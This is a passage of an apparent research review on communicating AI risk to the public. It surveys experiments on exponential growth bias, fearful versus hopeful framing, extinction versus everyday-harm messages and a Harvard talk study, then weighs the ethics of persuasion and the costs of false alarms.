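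Even if perceived risk does cause policy support, a small increase in worry would have too small an effect for Menon and Zhang to detect. Suppose their forecasts raised worry by 0.1 standard deviations and the 0.49 link were entirely causal. Support would then rise by about 0.05 standard deviations. With 1,830 people who had read a forecast and 610 who had not, the experiment would miss an effect smaller than about 0.09 standard deviations more than half the time. Their null result on policy is therefore compatible with a real effect of perceived risk, but it suggests that a single message about timelines is a poor way to increase support.

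### From support to law

Public support for slowing AI predates the alarming news of 2026. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast, while 2.5% thought it was too slow. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites polling in which about 60% of respondents supported the pause, but no government imposed one.

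Governments did take other steps. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophe, and in May 2024 a group of governments meeting in Seoul agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* treats this sequence as a sign that the perceived harm of losing control of AI drives state policy. But experts, officials and the public all became more worried at about the same time, so the order of events does not show whose worry affected policy. A declaration also requires much less of a government than a pause would. The paper cautions that greater concern does not necessarily lead to a corresponding change in policy.

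Politicians respond to the issues that decide votes, and American voters still rank AI well below the economy. Gun policy shows how this can matter even when a proposal is popular. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School, the US Senate voted on wider background checks for gun buyers. Polls showed that around nine in ten Americans supported such checks, but the proposal won 54 votes and needed 60. Fewer voters opposed the checks, but many of those who did cared enough to vote on that issue alone.

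Organised interests have a similar advantage. A strict licensing law might cost an AI company billions of dollars, so it will pay people to follow every amendment. Each voter gains only a small reduction in a risk that may never materialise, and hardly any voter will read the bill. In a 2014 study of 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that average citizens had little influence independent of the preferences of the affluent and of interest groups. Critics reply that the affluent and the middle class usually want the same thing, so their influence is hard to separate and ordinary citizens often get what they want anyway.

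AI companies sometimes support regulation, as Trump complained in September 2026. A company may prefer one national law to fifty state laws, or favour rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Its support can help a bill pass but also weaken the bill's requirements.

The gap between public opinion and law makes the sixth premise less important. Two-thirds of Americans already want more regulation of AI. If better information about exponential growth raised that to 70%, a senator who had ignored two-thirds could also ignore 70%. A smaller group that followed a particular bill and based their votes on it would be harder to ignore. Information could help create such a group if it made AI more salient to voters, but neither Menon and Zhang nor Bullock and colleagues measured salience.

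### What direct experience might change

Some people who expect AI to keep improving think that present attitudes are a poor guide to future ones. They think most of the public pays little attention to AI because it has not yet encountered a system that is obviously as capable as a person. They expect the public to become alarmed once it does, and governments may then come under pressure to take control of the most advanced projects. If they are right, forecasts and charts will affect people's attitudes less than seeing an AI system do their whole job for the first time.

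Evidence from current users is mixed. In the 2023 data, people who used AI or came across news and stories about it more often were slightly less supportive of a slowdown. That link disappeared once Bullock and colleagues accounted for trust, so familiarity may have made people more trusting, or trusting people may have sought out AI. By 2026, however, Gallup had found that attitudes were worsening most among young adults, who use AI more than older adults do. Surveys of users have mostly captured experience with tools like chatbots that help with job applications, which is very different from experience with agents that make those jobs unnecessary.

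Experience could also make people easier to teach. Lammers and colleagues suggest that their short corrections worked, where earlier ones had failed, because participants had watched the virus spread through other countries and had reason to care about it. They cite earlier research in Israel, where living through the hyperinflation of the early 1980s seems to have made people more receptive to instruction about exponential growth. A lesson about doubling times might therefore have little effect on people who have only read about AI, but a much larger effect on those who have seen two or three doublings in their own work.

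## What works in communicating AI risk

People who want to warn the public about AI can choose how to present a trend, how frightening to sound, which harms to discuss, and how much of an audience's time to ask for, though they can't arrange for everyone to watch a machine do their job. There is some evidence on each of these choices, but the best evidence on presenting a trend comes from an epidemic.

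### Percentages, doubling times and dates

In March 2020, Schonger and Sele gave 459 students at Swiss universities one of four versions of a question about a disease that starts with 974 cases. The disease grew equally fast in all four. The versions differed in whether they gave its growth as a percentage or as a doubling time, and in whether they asked for the number of cases after 30 days or the time until there were a million. The students were asked not to use calculators. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* gives the results:

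| Growth described as | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

Giving doubling times improved answers to both questions, and asking about time improved them even more. Some of the improvement probably comes from easier arithmetic. Hardly anybody can raise 1.26 to the 30th power in their head, but it is easier to work out that thirty days contain ten doublings, which multiply 974 by about a thousand to give roughly a million.

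Doubling times can also lead people to guess too high. When cases doubled every eight days, the median guess for the total after 30 days was 15,000, while the correct total was 13,105. Only 41% of participants guessed too low.

Knowing about exponential growth bias may not be enough to prevent it. Most of the students asked to estimate the number of cases guessed too low, yet more than 80% of them said afterwards that most other participants had guessed too low.

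The format mattered even more when the students had to judge what slowing the disease would achieve. Hand-washing and social distancing would cut its growth from 26% to 9% a day and prevent about 985,000 cases in a month. The median student who saw percentages thought they would prevent 8,600, and the median student who saw doubling times thought 82,000. When the question was instead how many days the measures would delay the millionth case, the median answer was 60 with percentages and 50, which was correct, with doubling times.

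People who argue for slowing AI could describe the benefit in the same way. Suppose a policy lengthened the doubling time of AI's abilities from four months to eight. After two years, they would have grown 8-fold instead of 64-fold. Equivalently, AI would take four years to reach the level it would otherwise reach in two. If the Swiss results also apply to AI, people will understand the description in terms of time better.

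The table below shows one AI trend in four ways. It uses METR's measurements of the software tasks that AI systems complete half the time, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025.

| Format | The trend |
|---|---|
| Percentage | The length of the tasks grew by about 15% a month |
| Doubling time | The length of the tasks doubled about every five months |
| Before and after | GPT-4 could do tasks that take a person three and a half minutes, and GPT-5 could do tasks that take three and a half hours |
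| Time to a threshold | At the same pace, AI would reach tasks that take a 40-hour week about 17 months after GPT-5 |

No published experiment appears to have compared these versions for AI. The forecasts Menon and Zhang gave participants resemble the last version, but included a date without the trend behind it.

The before-and-after version is probably the easiest to picture because it needs no arithmetic. But readers have to work out for themselves what comes next, and someone who ignores compounding could still expect the next 29 months to add another three and a half hours. The writer also chooses the two dates, and a different pair could make progress look faster or slower. The threshold version avoids arithmetic too, but only by assuming that the trend continues. An honest version has to include the words "at the same pace", and readers may forget them.

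Charts need testing as well. Researchers could borrow the design of *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment in which 122 volunteers saw the first 20 days of an invented epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30. Some charts had an ordinary scale and others a logarithmic one, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line. A logarithmic chart of AI progress shows whether the growth rate is steady, but a reader who misses the axis labels may think little is happening.

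A communicator can also have people work through the doublings themselves, which is the only format shown to have changed views on policy. Lammers and colleagues, and later Jäckle and Ettensperger, found that it raised support for some pandemic restrictions. Again, no published experiment appears to have tried it with AI.

### Fear, hope and belief in a remedy

In an experiment comparing frightening and hopeful messages about AI risk, a master's student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read an article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if criminals misused it or people lost control of it. One article discussed only the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read nothing.

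The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among people who read it, 9% rated the risk from AI as "extremely high", compared with 2% of those who read nothing, and the share who called it "extremely low" fell by two-thirds. The mixed article had the next largest effect and the hopeful one the smallest.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the three did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that hope builds more support for regulation than fear does. It gives better evidence that an article about catastrophic risk can raise support whatever its tone.

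The frightening article, however, was the most effective at raising support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and people who felt more hopeful after reading were less likely to want a pause. This makes sense if people see a pause as an emergency measure. Someone who has just read that researchers are making good progress on safety has less reason to think a pause is necessary.

The hopeful article seems to have won support for regulation because readers found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work. More fearful readers also tended to support regulation more, but belief that it would work appeared to matter even more. A simple calculation shows why it should. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe and that a new agency would reduce it to 19%. Eli thinks the chance is only 6% but that the agency would halve it. Eli is much less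 frightened than Dana but expects the agency to reduce the risk by three percentage points rather than one.

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992 that people who feel threatened try to deal with the danger if they think there is a way to do so. Otherwise, they deal with their fear instead, for example by deciding the warning is exaggerated. A warning about AI that offers no believable remedy could therefore produce the denial Meikle described.

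The experiment does not prove this explanation. The student assigned the articles at random, but not readers' beliefs about whether regulation works, and people who already liked regulation may have been more likely to say it would work. Each tone also had only one article, so any other difference between the articles could have caused the results. The student described the statistical analysis as messy, with too many tests and too few firm predictions. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same warning and give half of them an added account of how safety rules made flying less dangerous.

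The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly recommends that communicators move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain that people can design AI differently. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* says the advice rests partly on survey experiments with 8,255 American adults. The institute's main aims are less biased AI and more power for marginalised communities, so its advice may not suit warnings about losing control of AI.

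### Extinction or everyday harms

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They blame the poor reception of extinction warnings partly on exponential growth bias, which makes rapid takeover scenarios feel unrealistic. They also think people avoid reminders of death and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of these mechanisms in the case of AI.

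In October 2025, 1,063 American adults completed a maxdiff exercise, in which they repeatedly picked the most and least compelling of four messages from a set of 18. The aim was to find out what would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children also scored highly. Weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, followed by inequality and mental health, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was last or second-to-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

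This method ranks messages against one another and has no comparison group that saw no messages. One theme has to come first and another last whether all 18 messages would persuade people or none would, so the ranking can't show that warnings about extinction fail. In the experiment with 1,200 Americans, reading articles about catastrophic risk raised support for regulation compared with reading no article.

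People may also be poor judges of what would make them act. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs to politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. A message about jobs could therefore rank first without prompting anyone to call a senator.

Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could sharply lower a theme's average. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of a message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, meaning people chose the other two as most compelling about as often as they chose them as least compelling.

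Some critics of extinction warnings worry instead that the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits. A control group read none.

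The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, people who had read them thought immediate harms would have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = .051). The third experiment was larger and found no such drop.

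These experiments are a good test of whether worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. They are a weaker test of what the critics fear, because survey respondents can rate every risk as highly as they like, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between extinction and biased hiring software. Researchers could test this trade-off by asking participants to divide a fixed budget between the two problems.

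How vividly a communicator describes a harm also matters. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, and stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than stories with statistics. The difference between the stories is a stronger result than the overall increase, because any story may briefly raise concern just by bringing up the subject.

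### Good news about AI, and who delivers it

The public also hears from people promoting AI. In an American survey experiment, participants read an article about either the benefits or the risks of AI, and the researchers concluded that framing plays a crucial role in opinion. Among 862 Germans, a news-style article that stressed progress led to more trust in AI than one that stressed risk. Neither result shows that positive messages about AI weaken support for regulation.

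Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, measured this more directly. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read that AI helps the environment by saving energy, to read that it harms the environment by using a lot of energy, or to read nothing. Participants then gave their views on scales from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | After the favourable message | After the unfavourable message |
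|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI helps the environment | 20.5 points higher | 29.4 points lower |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 4.2 points lower (not significant) | 5.4 points higher |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | 15.4 points higher | 6.3 points lower |

According to the paper's summary, favourable messages lowered support for regulation, but the overall result was not statistically significant (p = .069). Only the version presented as news coverage had a significant effect, lowering support by 6 points. One significant result among several versions is weak evidence.

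Beliefs moved about five times as far as support for regulation. Someone can learn that AI uses a lot of electricity without deciding that it needs a new law, just as Menon and Zhang's participants became more worried about jobs without wanting different policies. Support for subsidies moved much further after the favourable message, perhaps because that message was about energy use in buildings, which the subsidy would pay to improve. A message may change support for a policy more when it is closely related to that policy. A campaign for mandatory safety tests might therefore do better to describe a failure that testing would have caught than AI risk in general.

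The unfavourable message discussed only energy, but it also lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. This gives some support to the strategy of Trippenbach and colleagues, who hope that concern about one harm will spread to others. The affect heuristic also predicts this result, since AI's effect on power bills is little evidence of whether AI will be good for humanity.

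Whether each message came from a scientist or a journalist made almost no difference. This suggests that a respected messenger may not make people more receptive to an unwelcome message, but both of these messengers are fairly neutral. Someone from a person's own party, church or trade might have a larger effect.

Another approach is to tell people that scientists agree. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which such messages increased support for AI that benefits society. Experts disagree about whether AI is likely to cause extinction, so a communicator could not honestly claim a consensus that it is, but could truthfully say that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders have signed a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority.

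### An hour at Harvard

Most of these experiments used a few headlines or a short article. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied what happens when people spend an hour on the subject. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. After his 13-minute talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions.

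Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards, while the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look larger than it was because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people near the middle could move it by a whole range. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

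| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers' answers changed the most, as would be expected if the arguments were new to them. Only two experts changed their answers, so the drop in that group means very little.

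The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Only about half of the roughly 180 attendees answered both surveys, and 40 people answered the first but not the second. If some of them left early because they found the talk unconvincing, the results overstate its effect.

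The study also had no comparison group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for an hour may give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously. One of the two was the speaker, so he had a stake in the outcome. An earlier study of American and Dutch participants, *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, also gave everyone the same message and compared their answers before and after.

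A better design would randomly assign people who sign up for the talk to one of two evenings a week apart. Researchers would survey everyone between the two events, when only half had heard the talk, and again some months later. They could also give a third group a one-page summary to find out whether the extra hour adds anything. Without a comparison like this, the Harvard results can't show that an in-depth talk works better than a short message.

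### Matching the message to the error

Communicators need to know which mistake people are making before they can correct it. People who underestimate how fast repeated doubling adds up need a clearer description of the trend. People who understand the trend but can't bear its consequences may need to hear about a remedy from someone they trust. People who are too frightened need to know how often the feared event happens and how unsure the experts are.

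| Error | Possible correction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth bias | Doubling times or time to a threshold | Tested for an epidemic, inferred for AI |
| Exponential growth bias | Working through each doubling | Tested for an epidemic, inferred for AI |
| Motivated reasoning | A believable remedy | Inferred from support for AI regulation |
| Motivated reasoning | A trusted source | Scientists and journalists tested for AI, with little difference between them; other sources inferred |
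| Excessive alarm | Base rates | Inferred |
| Excessive alarm | A range of expert estimates | Inferred |

The experiment with hopeful and frightening articles measured support for regulation, not whether people weighed evidence more fairly. A hopeful reader might support a new agency and still dismiss every study that predicts mass unemployment. The proposed remedy also has to be acceptable to the audience, because people tend to doubt a problem when they dislike its solution, a bias called solution aversion.

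A base rate is how common something is in a whole group. An office worker who has read about three firms that replaced their staff with AI may think this is happening everywhere, unless she also learns how many firms did not. The closest test of whether base rates correct this impression is the experiment by Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, in which scientific findings on automation reduced participants' concern about it.

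Nobody can give a base rate for human extinction, so a communicator has to rely on expert estimates and show how much they vary. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar disaster was 5%. The average was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave much larger numbers. It would be fairer to give both figures, since the median alone hides that minority and the average alone overstates how worried the typical researcher is. It would also be fairer to add that nobody has a proven method for making such estimates.

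People in a mixed audience may make opposite mistakes. A chart that corrects one reader's growth bias could push another, who is already too frightened, further from the truth. A website could deal with this by having visitors enter their own forecasts before they see the evidence, which a billboard can't do.

### When correction becomes persuasion

A campaign with five accurate charts of AI progress could choose the one that leads people to make the most accurate forecasts, which is correction, or the one that most increases support for a pause, which is persuasion. The distinction holds even if both lead to the same chart. There is nothing wrong with arguing for a law, but it is misleading for a campaign to present its arguments as a neutral correction of other people's biases.

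Most research on communicating AI risk measures whether people became more worried or more supportive. It rarely measures whether their beliefs became more accurate. Kestin and Soares treat their audience's increased confidence as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs, but an audience misled by a skilled speaker would also feel more confident.

Trippenbach and colleagues openly aim to mobilise people. They recommend using the availability heuristic to raise AI's salience, by telling vivid stories of present-day harm "regardless of how common they may be". A defender could say that the stories are true and that people would otherwise ignore a real danger. The objection is that the campaign knowingly gives readers a false idea of how often these harms happen.

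Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that concern about chatbots and children could lead to independent audits and safety tests, which would also guard against catastrophes. If a parent signs a petition to protect children, and its organisers mainly want to prevent extinction, they should tell her. She may be glad to support both aims, but if she finds out later, she may feel used, and opponents will have an easy way to discredit the campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that opponents could dismiss AI risk as a "moral panic", and that politicians could settle for parental controls, which would do nothing about the larger danger.

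One check on a method is whether a communicator would still use it if it lowered concern. A group that shows doubling times when growth is fast should be willing to show them when growth slows, and a group that tells stories about victims should not object when an AI company tells the story of a patient whose life its software saved.

### What a false alarm costs

Meikle thought that the harm of warning people about changes that never come "seems to pale" beside the harm of leaving them unaware. For a large enough danger, a simple calculation supports him. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary warning, a warning that would prevent it is worthwhile even if the chance of catastrophe is only about 1 in 1,000. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how society should treat such risks, notes that many critics want existential risks to get less attention. The editors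 of *Nature*, for example, wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

The calculation assumes that warnings do little harm, which is not true of all of them. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists ten years later, and a student who avoided the field on his advice gave up a good career for nothing. Warnings can also cause needless anxiety. A government that hears how powerful AI will soon be may decide to build it faster, before its rivals do.

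Meikle was writing about raising awareness, which imposes a much smaller burden than a law. But people raise awareness of AI risk largely because they want someone to act on it. A long pause in AI development would delay new medicines as well as new dangers, and if the alarm proved false, patients would have waited for no reason. Meikle's argument is strongest for preparations that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as testing new systems or planning support for people who lose their jobs.

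False alarms also reduce trust. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a forecaster is reliable. The forecaster says he is 90% sure that AI will replace most teachers by 2026, and it doesn't. If a reliable forecaster would be wrong about such a claim 10% of the time and an unreliable one 60% of the time, the listener should now think there is only a 14% chance that this forecaster is reliable. If he had put the chance of replacement at 30%, the same outcome would have left the listener's trust almost unchanged, at 54%. Giving an honest probability therefore protects a forecaster's credibility, although it makes the headline less striking.

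Some evidence suggests that lost trust can lead to deaths. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms. Later studies of how residents respond to warnings have had mixed results. The problem is worse for AI forecasts because they take much longer to check. Tornado forecasters learn within the hour whether a warning was right, so they soon find out how often they are wrong and can adjust. Someone who warns that AI will cause a catastrophe within 20 years may spend most of that time being called an alarmist, whether or not the warning is right.
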